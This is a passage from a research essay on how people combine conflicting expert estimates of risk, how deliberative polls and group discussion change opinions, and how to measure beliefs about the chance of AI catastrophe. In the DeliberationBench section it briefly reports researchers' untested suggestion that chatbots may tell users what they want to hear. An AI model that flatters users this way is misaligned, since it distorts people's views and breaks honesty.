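The last two rows show that the right answer depends on how the experts arrived at their estimates, although both rows are extreme cases because people who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. A briefing that gives only the estimates leaves that information out. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, makes the same point about a range from a single source. If the range reflects a bookmaker's profit margin, the best estimate depends on how the bookmaker applies that margin. For a range of 0.38% to 3%, two of his formulas give 0.39% and 2.92%, which are close to the two ends of the range.

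Most people seem to choose an estimate close to the middle. Smithson reanalysed a study in 24 countries, in which people read phrases such as "very unlikely" in sentences from climate reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability intended. The best estimate was within five percentage points of the midpoint between the other two 75% of the time, and his two alternative formulas predicted it less well. A five-point margin is too coarse to compare the formulas for risks as small as those in the tournament, because every formula's prediction would have fallen within it. People may also treat their own range differently from a disagreement between two experts.

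### Whether people give more weight to the higher estimate

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, tested how people combine two conflicting risk estimates. They recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine moving to one of two areas where pollution caused disease. For Area A, respondents saw the results of two studies, for example 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. Area B had a single known risk, which a computer adjusted until the respondent found the two areas equally attractive. Anyone who averaged the two studies would settle on 175 cases per million for Area B.

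| What respondents saw | Respondents | Average answer | Chose 240 | Chose 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
| An earlier study finding 110 and a later one finding 240 | 94 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| An earlier study finding 240 and a later one finding 110 | 74 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

The median answers were between 175 and 185, close to the midpoint of 175. The averages moved because a minority of respondents ignored one study, usually the one they had read first. The average of 191 in the first row implies a weight of 62% on the higher figure, but reversing the order cuts that weight to 46%. The two rows together average 181, and chance could account for the six-point difference from the midpoint. When the two figures were closer together, at 150 and 200, the average was 178 in either order. Respondents therefore leaned only slightly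 towards the higher estimate, and the order of the studies mattered more when the gap between the estimates was wide.

The same researchers found that people favored the higher estimate more strongly when the sources were named. In *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999), respondents saw two estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution, both from government scientists, both from scientists in the polluting industry, or one from each. They gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate whoever it came from, particularly when the experts disagreed. Smokers did so less than nonsmokers. It is a little surprising that respondents favored the higher estimate regardless of its source, because Goldman would have advised them to distrust the industry's scientists.

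These experiments may measure caution as well as belief. A respondent who thinks the true risk in Area A is 175 might still accept a known risk of 190 in Area B because she dislikes uncertainty. If so, asking respondents directly for their estimates would show a smaller tilt or none.

Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, had 608 college students forecast their region's average temperature for 2011–2020, showed them forecasts attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, and then let them revise their own. On average, the students didn't overreact to the outside forecasts. Their revised forecast was a weighted average of their original and the two new ones, and they gave their original more weight when the outside forecasts were further apart.

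The two sets of results may be compatible. Viscusi and colleagues used an imaginary area so that respondents would have no earlier opinion about it, while Cameron's students had just seen local temperature records and written down a forecast. People who already have an opinion can keep it instead of having to choose between the experts. Participants in a deliberative poll on AI would be more like Cameron's students, since they answer the same question before the briefing. Her students weren't a representative sample, though, and a few degrees of warming is a much more familiar quantity than a chance of extinction.

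### What disagreement does to trust

People may also conclude that the experts don't know what they are talking about. Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) reports three studies comparing sources that contradicted each other with sources that agreed on a vague but equally uninformative message. People found the contradictory sources less credible, whether the outcome was good or bad. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspicious and puts them in the uncomfortable position of having to disagree with somebody.

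But they didn't always prefer to avoid conflict. When the outcome was bad, they were almost evenly divided between conflicting and vague messages. When a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer the conflicting ones, perhaps because they welcomed a source who offered some hope. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people choosing between gambles treated two conflicting probabilities much like a vague range, unless they had to choose directly between the two. Participants in an ordinary briefing never see the vague alternative, so their dislike of conflict may be weaker than in some experiments.

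Lay people also respond to how experts express their estimates. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing of Climate Models Projections*, showed 130 students pairs of forecasts of sea-level rise in southern California. In one pair, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both predicted 10 to 40 inches. Students rated the conflicting pair least favourably, although the two pairs covered the same range. In a second experiment, people treated overlapping ranges much like agreement and non-overlapping ranges like conflict.

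An organiser could ask each AI expert for a range. Two experts who say "between 0.1% and 5%" and "between 2% and 40%" would probably seem less at odds than two who say 1% and 20%. The ranges would be honest if they reflected the experts' real uncertainty. If experts widened them to look more agreeable, participants would trust the experts more but have a poorer understanding of their dispute.

People's explanations for a dispute depend partly on who they are. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 US adults about 56 kinds of forecast, which covered subjects from crime to climate change and looked up to 50 years ahead. Each person rated how much experts disagreed on seven of the forecasts, and rated possible reasons for the disagreement. The researchers then examined which reasons were associated with ratings of high disagreement.

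- Among people who scored lower on tests of numeracy and reasoning, forecasts that seemed more disputed were also those whose experts seemed less competent.
- Among people who scored higher, they were those on more complex and random subjects, though also those whose experts seemed more biased.
- Among people who said they knew a fair amount about the subject, the only clear link was with bias.

These are correlations between average ratings, so they don't prove that anyone inferred incompetence or bias from a dispute. For the lower-scoring group, perceived competence explained only 11% of the variation. People can also believe several explanations at once. Dieckmann and colleagues cite an earlier US survey in which 55% of respondents chose all the causes offered: incompetence, self-interest and a lack of scientific knowledge.

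If the pattern holds for AI, participants who follow AI news would be the most likely to think the experts are biased, and a briefing might lead others to think so too. Organisers could counter this by explaining what the experts disagree about. A participant who knows that two experts disagree about how fast AI will improve has less reason to suppose that one of them must be incompetent or dishonest.

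### What to expect from a two-sided briefing on AI

None of these experiments was about AI, and most involved much smaller disagreements. The two studies in Greensboro differed by a factor of about two, while the tournament's medians differ by a factor of nearly eight and individual experts by far more. Predictions based on these experiments are therefore rough.

Alarm alone would probably raise estimates only slightly after a two-sided briefing. If one expert said 1% and another 50%, an even split would give 25.5%, and a weight of 55% on the higher figure would give 28%. A poll with 202 participants and 273 controls would probably miss a difference that small. The order in which the experts speak could matter more. With the weights from Greensboro, participants who heard the worried expert last would average about 32%, and those who heard the sceptic last about 24%. In the Finnish experiment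 on COVID-19 restrictions, the order made no clear difference once everyone had heard both sides, but participants there had a weekend to talk. Organisers could easily guard against an order effect by reversing the order for half the sample.

Participants seem likely to lose some trust in the experts, especially if each expert gives a single precise figure. This loss might not show up in the participants' estimates, because someone who decides that nobody knows anything could answer 50%, repeat her first answer or refuse to give a number.

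Cameron's result suggests that participants would also rely heavily on their prior opinions because the experts are so far apart. Suppose two participants begin at 2% and 40%, and the experts again say 1% and 50%. If participants put 70% of the weight on their prior opinion and 30% on the experts' average, they end at 9% and 36%. If they put only 20% on their prior opinion, they end at 21% and 28%. The participants' average is similar in both cases (22% and 25%), but the gap between them falls from 27 points to 8.

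## What small-group discussion adds to the briefing

In the experiments on conflicting estimates, each person weighed the numbers alone. Participants in a deliberative poll also discuss them for hours with a dozen strangers, which costs far more than sending everyone a booklet. If reading the booklet would change their minds as much, organisers could survey many more people for the same money. If people in groups tend to go along with the majority, discussion could make the result worse.

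### Separating the briefing from the discussion

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. They interviewed 1,032 people, 133 of whom came for a weekend to consider what service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing booklet on both topics. On Saturday morning, eight randomly chosen groups discussed the airport while the other eight discussed revenue sharing. All the participants then answered the questionnaire on both topics before the groups switched. Since everyone had received the booklet and had the same weeks to talk about it at home, a difference between the halves should come from the morning's session.

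The difference was large on revenue sharing. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had just discussed it moved 0.313 away from full local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, while those who had spent the morning discussing the airport moved by −0.012. By the end of the weekend, after its own session on revenue sharing, the airport group had moved by a similar amount, 0.318.

The airport results were much less clear. People who had discussed it moved by 0.168 and the others by 0.085, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the change seems to have happened before the weekend, as people read the briefing and talked to family and colleagues. Farrar and colleagues think the airport was too familiar. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation’s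 Effects* also reports that, across seven deliberative polls, average opinion tended to move less when participants knew more beforehand (a correlation of −0.61).

AI catastrophe now gets as much news coverage as New Haven's airport did, but most people probably know about as little of the arguments as New Haven residents knew about revenue sharing. Discussion could therefore still change their views, unless the coverage has already fixed them.

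A much larger experiment assigned information and deliberation separately. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020), Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,001 adults in Tanzania about what the country should do with natural gas discovered off its coast. They showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video with arguments for and against the main options. They then invited 401 of the 702, again at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 went. Participants alternated between discussion in groups of about 15 and questions to experts. Weeks later, interviewers reached 93% of the original sample by phone. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people in places where nobody saw the video.

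| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for selling gas abroad over using it for cheap energy | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying revenue directly to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |

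People learned from the video, but it did not detectably change their opinions, while the event changed several opinions. The event did not simply persuade people of orthodox economics. The International Monetary Fund traditionally advises saving a windfall like this one, but participants wanted to spend it both before and after the event.

Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, rather than information, changed people's minds, but this is right only if deliberation includes questioning experts. The event lasted two days and the video half an hour, and people who attended gained more than twice as much knowledge as those who only watched the video. Some of the apparent effect of discussion may therefore come from learning more. The New Haven experiment has the same limitation, because each session combined small-group discussion with a panel of experts.

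In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that members of an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue changed their attitudes more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They argue that much of deliberation is private thinking that happens as people listen. This is only one jury, and the first phase has an advantage because the people who are easiest to persuade may already have changed their minds before the second. The result appears to conflict with those from New Haven and Tanzania, but it is compatible with them, because juries usually hear their witnesses in the information phase, whereas the other two studies counted the experts as part of the deliberation. In all three cases, opinions may have changed mostly when people had hours to listen to experts and think.

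These studies cannot show how much participants gain from talking to one another. A poll on AI catastrophe could measure this by giving everyone the booklet and randomly assigning 800 people to four equal groups: no further treatment, expert sessions, small-group discussion, or both. Comparing the 400 who had discussions with the 400 who did not would isolate the effect of discussion. If changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as assumed earlier, an average effect of about 3.5 points would be statistically significant. The threshold would be somewhat higher after allowing for the influence that group members have on one another.

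### How a group can lead its members astray

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicts that deliberating groups will become more extreme in the direction they already lean, a tendency known as group polarization. Suppose ten members of a group of 13 are worried about AI. The group will probably hear more reasons to worry than reasons not to, and anyone who wants the others' approval has a reason to sound at least as worried as they are. The group's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe might rise from 30% to 40%. In a mostly unworried group, the same process might lower it from 3% to 1%.

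Another danger is that confident people talk more and others defer to them, often because the speakers are male, richer or better educated. In a discussion of AI, a software developer could easily become the group's unofficial expert, even if he has never thought about extinction before.

Members may also move towards the group's average because disagreeing is unpleasant. This conformity could look like consensus even if nobody had been persuaded.

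Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for all three patterns in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They examined how each small group's opinion changed on each issue, which gave them 2,601 cases.

- *Polarization.* Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases. On average they moved very slightly towards the midpoint, by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.
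- *Domination.* Groups moved towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members in slightly under half of cases.
- *Convergence.* Opinions within a group grew closer in 60% of cases, but the average standard deviation fell by only 0.013.

These numbers are small even though participants did change their opinions, by an average of 0.203. The format of deliberative polls probably helps keep them small, because random assignment gives most groups a mix of views and private questionnaires spare people from having to agree. Studies of deliberation in general are less reassuring. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, which found that polarization rose in about half and fell in the other half.

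The findings on domination only partly address the worry about confident speakers. Luskin and colleagues measured movement towards the views of socially advantaged members, so they would have missed the influence of a persuasive person who was neither rich nor well educated. Moderators can limit that influence by controlling speaking time. The Stanford platform described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* does this automatically, with a queue, a 45-second limit on each turn and prompts for people who have stayed silent.

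In Tanzania, participants' final views had no clear relationship to the initial views of the other people in their group, but the estimates were imprecise. On direct payments, for instance, the data can't rule out that someone placed in a group one point more favourable would have ended up half a point more favourable. The result for facilitators was much more precise, and there was no sign that they had pulled participants towards their own opinions. Sandefur and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in São Tomé and Príncipe, where discussions about oil money mostly followed the group leaders' views. The Tanzanian facilitators had instructions not to share their opinions and to let participants do the talking.

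### Reconsideration or conformity

A large shift in a group's average estimate doesn't show why people moved. If one member of a five-person group confidently keeps putting the probability of AI catastrophe at 40%, the other four might drift halfway towards his figure, or they might ignore him and each change their estimate after thinking about the arguments.

| Participant | Before | After drifting towards 40% | After reconsidering |
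|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 21% | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Carla | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Dev | 48% | 44% | 25% |
| *Average* | *20%* | *30%* | *30%* |

Both versions end with the same four estimates, so the spread is identical, and the average rises from 20% to 30% in each. They differ in who holds which estimate. When everyone drifts, they stay in the same order, from Ana at the bottom to Dev at the top, but when they reconsider, Dev drops below Ana.

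Goyal and colleagues measure this reordering, which they call opinion mixing, with a statistic called Kendall's τ. It compares every possible pair of participants before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four people make six pairs. If all four drift, every pair keeps its order and τ is 1. If they reconsider as in the table, three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.

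People who answer carelessly will also change places, so τ is informative only when compared with a control group's. Goyal and colleagues had control groups for two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, covered harassment in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and τ was lower for participants on 69 of 71 questions. The second, in 2023, covered generative AI, and the median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls.

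Deliberation clearly reordered opinions in both polls, but only slightly. Among controls, who received no briefing and took no part in the discussions, τ was 0.296, which means that 35% of pairs of people changed order (counting ties, which the researchers broke at random). Among participants, 38% of pairs did. Most of the reordering would apparently have happened without deliberation, which fits Converse's finding that many people's survey answers are unstable.

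Opinion mixing can also come from conformity. Goyal and colleagues calculated τ across all participants, who had talked in many separate groups. Suppose Ana starts out less worried than Dev, then Ana joins a worried group and Dev joins an unworried one. If both conform, Ana could end up more worried than Dev without either of them weighing an argument. Researchers could check for this by calculating τ within each group, because people who drift towards the same figure would tend to keep their order.

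Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups at a third event, held online with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. They compared how much support speakers expressed for a proposal with how much the group's opinion changed. In groups whose statements were on average halfway between neutral and supportive, support rose by about 0.8 points more on a ten-point scale than in groups whose statements were neutral on average. The relationship also held, slightly more weakly, for people who said nothing about the proposal. It was stronger when speakers justified their positions, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

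This is limited evidence that reasoned argument changes minds, because there was no control group. A group that already found a proposal persuasive from the briefing might both praise it more and move further towards it. The justification rating also measured only whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. On AI catastrophe, a story about a chatbot behaving strangely would score better than a careful argument without examples, even if the story had little to do with the chance of extinction.

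### What happens when people talk to a chatbot

In *DeliberationBench*, conversations with a chatbot tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models in conversations that lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of participants who discussed a proposal said their views had changed. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

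If ten minutes with a chatbot moves average opinion in roughly the same direction as days with other people and experts, the arguments and information probably account for a good part of the shift. Discussion with other people may matter more for the spread of opinions than for the average. The standard deviation of people's answers grew by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale after the chatbot conversations but shrank by 0.13 in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, while a fellow citizen with opposing views is less likely to.

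The contrast may not be real. The increase in spread after the chatbot conversations was not significantly different from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07), and some of the narrowing in the polls may have come from answering the same questions twice. In the 2022 Meta poll, the variance of the control group's answers typically fell by 6.8%. That would reduce a standard deviation of 3 on a ten-point scale by about 0.1, which is most of the 0.13 fall seen in the polls.

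The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human discussion, because nobody randomly assigned people from the same pool to a chatbot or a discussion group. Hewitt and colleagues recruited their participants from Prolific, an online recruitment site for studies, two to six years after the polls. The polls also lasted much longer and used briefing booklets and expert panels. A correlation across proposals shows that opinions tended to move in similar directions, but they could have moved by different amounts or for different reasons.

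None of the proposals asked for a probability of catastrophe. An organiser who used a chatbot for that question would have the added problem that the chatbot is made by a company whose future depends on the answer.

### What discussion could add on AI catastrophe

Discussion can spread understanding of an argument. If one person in a group of 13 understands Roman Yampolskiy's point that a failure to control AI might leave no chance to try again, all 13 could understand it an hour later. Yann LeCun's reply that AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up can spread the same way, but only if somebody in the group can explain it. A randomly assigned group may have nobody who can, so moderators have good reason to work through the arguments on both sides of the briefing.

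A group can discover through discussion that it has misread the experts, but not which expert is right, because discussion can't supply evidence that the experts lack. New Haven's participants could learn whether state law let towns share tax revenue, and across eight such factual questions, correct answers rose from 37% to 59% by the end of the weekend. Residents of different towns could also tell one another things that the booklet left out. But nobody in the public or on the panel knows how often advanced AI systems would develop dangerous goals.

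Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its estimate is accurate. If all 13 members settle on 10% after reading the same booklet, they are like Goldman's followers, whose agreement with an expert adds little to the expert's own opinion. Any error in the booklet could affect all of them. If discussion cut the standard deviation of participants' estimates from 25 percentage points to 15 without teaching anyone anything new about the risk, the public would still look more certain about AI.

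Discussion may be more useful for choosing a policy, because it can help people agree on what the disagreement is about. For example, AI development could be allowed to continue, licensed, or stopped. Most people can probably place these options on a line from least to most restrictive, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If too many people rank the options in other ways, majority votes can form a cycle in which continuing beats licensing, licensing beats stopping, and stopping beats continuing. In New Haven, the share of participants whose rankings of the revenue-sharing options fitted the same line, using whichever line fitted the most people, rose from 52% to 80%. Farrar and colleagues could trace much of this rise to the sessions themselves. During the first session, the share rose by 21 percentage points among people discussing revenue sharing and by 7 among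 people discussing the airport.

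## Measuring belief in AI catastrophe before and after a briefing

Participants in a deliberative poll answer the original questionnaire again after the discussion. A scale from 0 to 10 works well enough for questions about an airport or a tax. Beliefs about the probability of AI catastrophe are much harder to measure, because many people have only a vague sense that it is unlikely, and the form of the question can determine the number they give.

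### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 members of the public some of the same questions. Williams, who helped the institute write up its results, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and US. Their median estimates were 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered what he had learned from the superforecasters and experts that random people on the internet couldn't have told him.

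The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

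The estimate for AI had dropped by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. Anyone who used these answers in a cost-benefit analysis of AI policy would reach opposite conclusions depending on which survey they read.

However, AI's share of the total risk changed little. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the second. Comparing medians from separate questions is rough, but respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea how large any of the dangers are.

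### Why the answers collapsed

One explanation is that asking for percentages raises people's estimates. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely will probably write 1% or 2%, because smaller percentages need a decimal point. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, and odds for things like lotteries. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her how likely extinction from AI was, she said she had to be an optimist and answered about 15%.

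People also generally see a 5% chance as less risky than 1 in 20, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers. To express the same mild worry, a person would therefore need to give a higher probability as a percentage than as odds. This could explain some of the difference, but it can't plausibly account for a factor of 600,000.

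Alternatively, the examples may have pulled estimates down. When the researchers removed the rarest examples and asked again, several respondents picked the lowest number left on the list. They may have wanted to say that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything the researchers could name. In that case, their figure depended on where the list stopped.

Karger also suspects that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If he is right, both surveys recorded the same belief, "very unlikely", and neither number means much. This explanation seems the most likely, and it would strengthen the other two, because someone with a firm estimate of 2% would have no reason to change it after reading about lightning.

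The survey can't settle the matter, because the second version changed the answer format, added examples and repeated the question all at once. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples of rare events. Commenters on the announcement suggested something similar. One group would see the chance of dying by lightning as 0.0003%, and another would see odds for ordinary events only, such as a die landing on five.

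Even surveys that ask for percentages can disagree a lot. In an earlier survey of Americans, Rethink Priorities found that the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, over seven times the figure from the tournament's graduates. The most common answer was around 1%, so accurate news reports of the same survey could give very different impressions depending on which figure they used.

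The institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts by September 2024, when Karger gave his interview. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, since most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The employee is probably right, but another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. A drop of only three orders of magnitude would turn the experts' 3% into 0.003%.

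When participants in a deliberative poll change their estimates, it can be hard to tell whether their beliefs have changed. Suppose they begin by answering in odds and give a median of 1 in a million. They then spend a weekend hearing experts say 1%, 10% and 50%, and afterwards the median is 1 in 20. Some of them may have found the arguments alarming, while others may only have learned what sort of number people use when they talk about AI. A control group wouldn't remove this problem, because its members never hear the experts' numbers.

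### Asking about small probabilities more carefully

Researchers can't check anyone's estimate of extinction risk, but they can test answer formats on rare events whose frequency they know. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Participants estimated, for example, how likely a person is to die from a lightning strike or a falling fridge, and the researchers compared how accurate the estimates were under each format. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others, though Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up.

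Karger tried the idea on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate higher and more accurate, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's estimates. Karger cautioned that one success doesn't show that they help on average.

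A commenter in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the institute's plans, proposed asking in stages. Respondents would first choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The commenter also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 5% for extinction from any cause and 4% for AI would see that they were attributing 80% of the danger to AI, and could change either number. Both ideas are inexpensive and would suit a poll with moderators available to explain the question.

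*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises the deeper objection that extinction from AI has no good comparison class. Forecasters can compare a political crisis with earlier crises, but extinct animals and the industrial revolution are poor guides to what advanced AI would do to humanity. Practice with bee stings won't fix that, but it could still help a poll, which is meant to measure what people believe. A person who has learned to tell 1% from 1 in a million can report her belief accurately even if the belief is wrong.

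Adding words to the numbers may help too. Mandel and Irwin (2023) ran an experiment with 1,202 people on ways to communicate expert judgements of probability. People distinguished low from high probabilities better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Numbers also reduced the "fifty-fifty blip", the tendency to say 50% when one has no idea. The experiment tested how people understand other people's probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about how they express their own.

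The briefing can interfere with the measurement. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, studied a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after they learn the probability of every path to it. Suppose a booklet lists five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, gives each a 2% chance, and explains that at most one can happen. The total is 10%, but a reader who has just seen 2% five times may give a lower figure. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. Reporting the median would limit the influence of such people.

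### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured the probability people assigned to AI catastrophe before and after they heard arguments about it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

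Before and after the event, attendees used their phones to answer an anonymous survey. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. People chose from seven labeled ranges, from under 5% ("very unlikely or impossible") to above 95% ("near certain"). About 180 people attended. The first survey was completed by 129 people and the second by 113, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two.

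The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares summarise this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints of the ranges, but a median can jump a whole range when a few people move to the next range. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

People who had known little about the subject moved the most:

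| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about it. Among those who knew a little, nine moved up and none moved down. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of all nine moving up would have been 1 in 512. The apparent reversal among experts is much weaker evidence because it comes from two people, who would both move down a quarter of the time if they moved at random.

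Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them, or because their opinions were weaker and any good speaker could have shifted them. To tell these apart, an organiser could have a similar audience hear a sceptic such as Yann LeCun. If newcomers moved just as far the other way, that would suggest their movement at Harvard had more to do with how easily newcomers are swayed than with the arguments. Kestin and Soares's measure of familiarity is also a problem, because they asked about it only after the event, when people whose views had just changed might have been more inclined to feel that they had known very little.

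Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the proportion who felt very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. Among those who had known a little, confidence rose by 0.80. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. But an assured speaker with no opponent would probably make people more worried and more certain, whether or not his arguments were sound. Newcomers who understood how far experts disagree might reasonably have left less confident than they arrived. A deliberative poll should therefore ask about confidence.

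The conversation was more balanced than the talk. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and put them to Soares. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than other kinds of AI because they learn from human data and so may understand human values better. However, Soares could answer each objection, and nobody on stage was there to argue the sceptical case. Both men were also the study's authors, and one had a book to promote.

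The audience was self-selected, since everyone there had chosen to attend an evening about a book whose title predicts that everyone dies. Answers went up for 29 people and down for only 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But there was no control group, and we cannot tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree but do not remove it.

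Missing answers are a smaller worry. Forty people took only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel out the rise, their estimates would have had to fall by 14 points on average, which is possible only if the event repelled many of them.

### Which change is larger?

The ranges in the Harvard survey also show that the size of a shift depends on how researchers measure it. Percentage points are the obvious unit. The main alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

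log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 2.5% has log-odds of −3.66. The table gives the size of each step between the midpoints of neighbouring ranges.

| Step | Percentage points | Odds multiply by | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% to 5–20% | 10 | 5.6 | 1.72 |
| 5–20% to 20–40% | 17.5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 20–40% to 40–60% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 40–60% to 60–80% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
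| 60–80% to 80–95% | 17.5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 80–95% to above 95% | 10 | 5.6 | 1.72 |

Suppose a briefing moves a sceptic from the lowest range to the next one, and a worried person from 20–40% to 40–60%. The worried person has changed twice as much as the sceptic in percentage points, but only half as much in log-odds.

The choice of scale can even determine whether the average rises or falls. If the sceptic moves up from the lowest range to 5–20%, and another participant moves down from 40–60% to 20–40%, their average falls by 5 percentage points but rises by 0.44 in log-odds. If half of a poll's sample made the first move and half made the second, pollsters could truthfully report that deliberation had made the public either less or more worried, depending on the scale.

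In the tournament, according to Karger, the experts' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by 18% in log-odds, from 2.54 to 2.09. Karger put little weight on the convergence, partly because the forecasts weren't independent and the news was changing at the same time.

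The better unit depends on the question. Percentage points suit questions about policy, because expected loss is proportional to the probability. Cutting the risk of extinction from 50% to 40% saves ten times as many expected lives as cutting it from 1% to zero. Log-odds suit questions about persuasion, because in Bayes' theorem a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. An argument that triples everyone's odds adds 1.10 to each person's log-odds, wherever they started. In percentage points, the same argument would take one person from 1% to 2.9% and another from 30% to 56%, so it would seem to have persuaded the second person far more.

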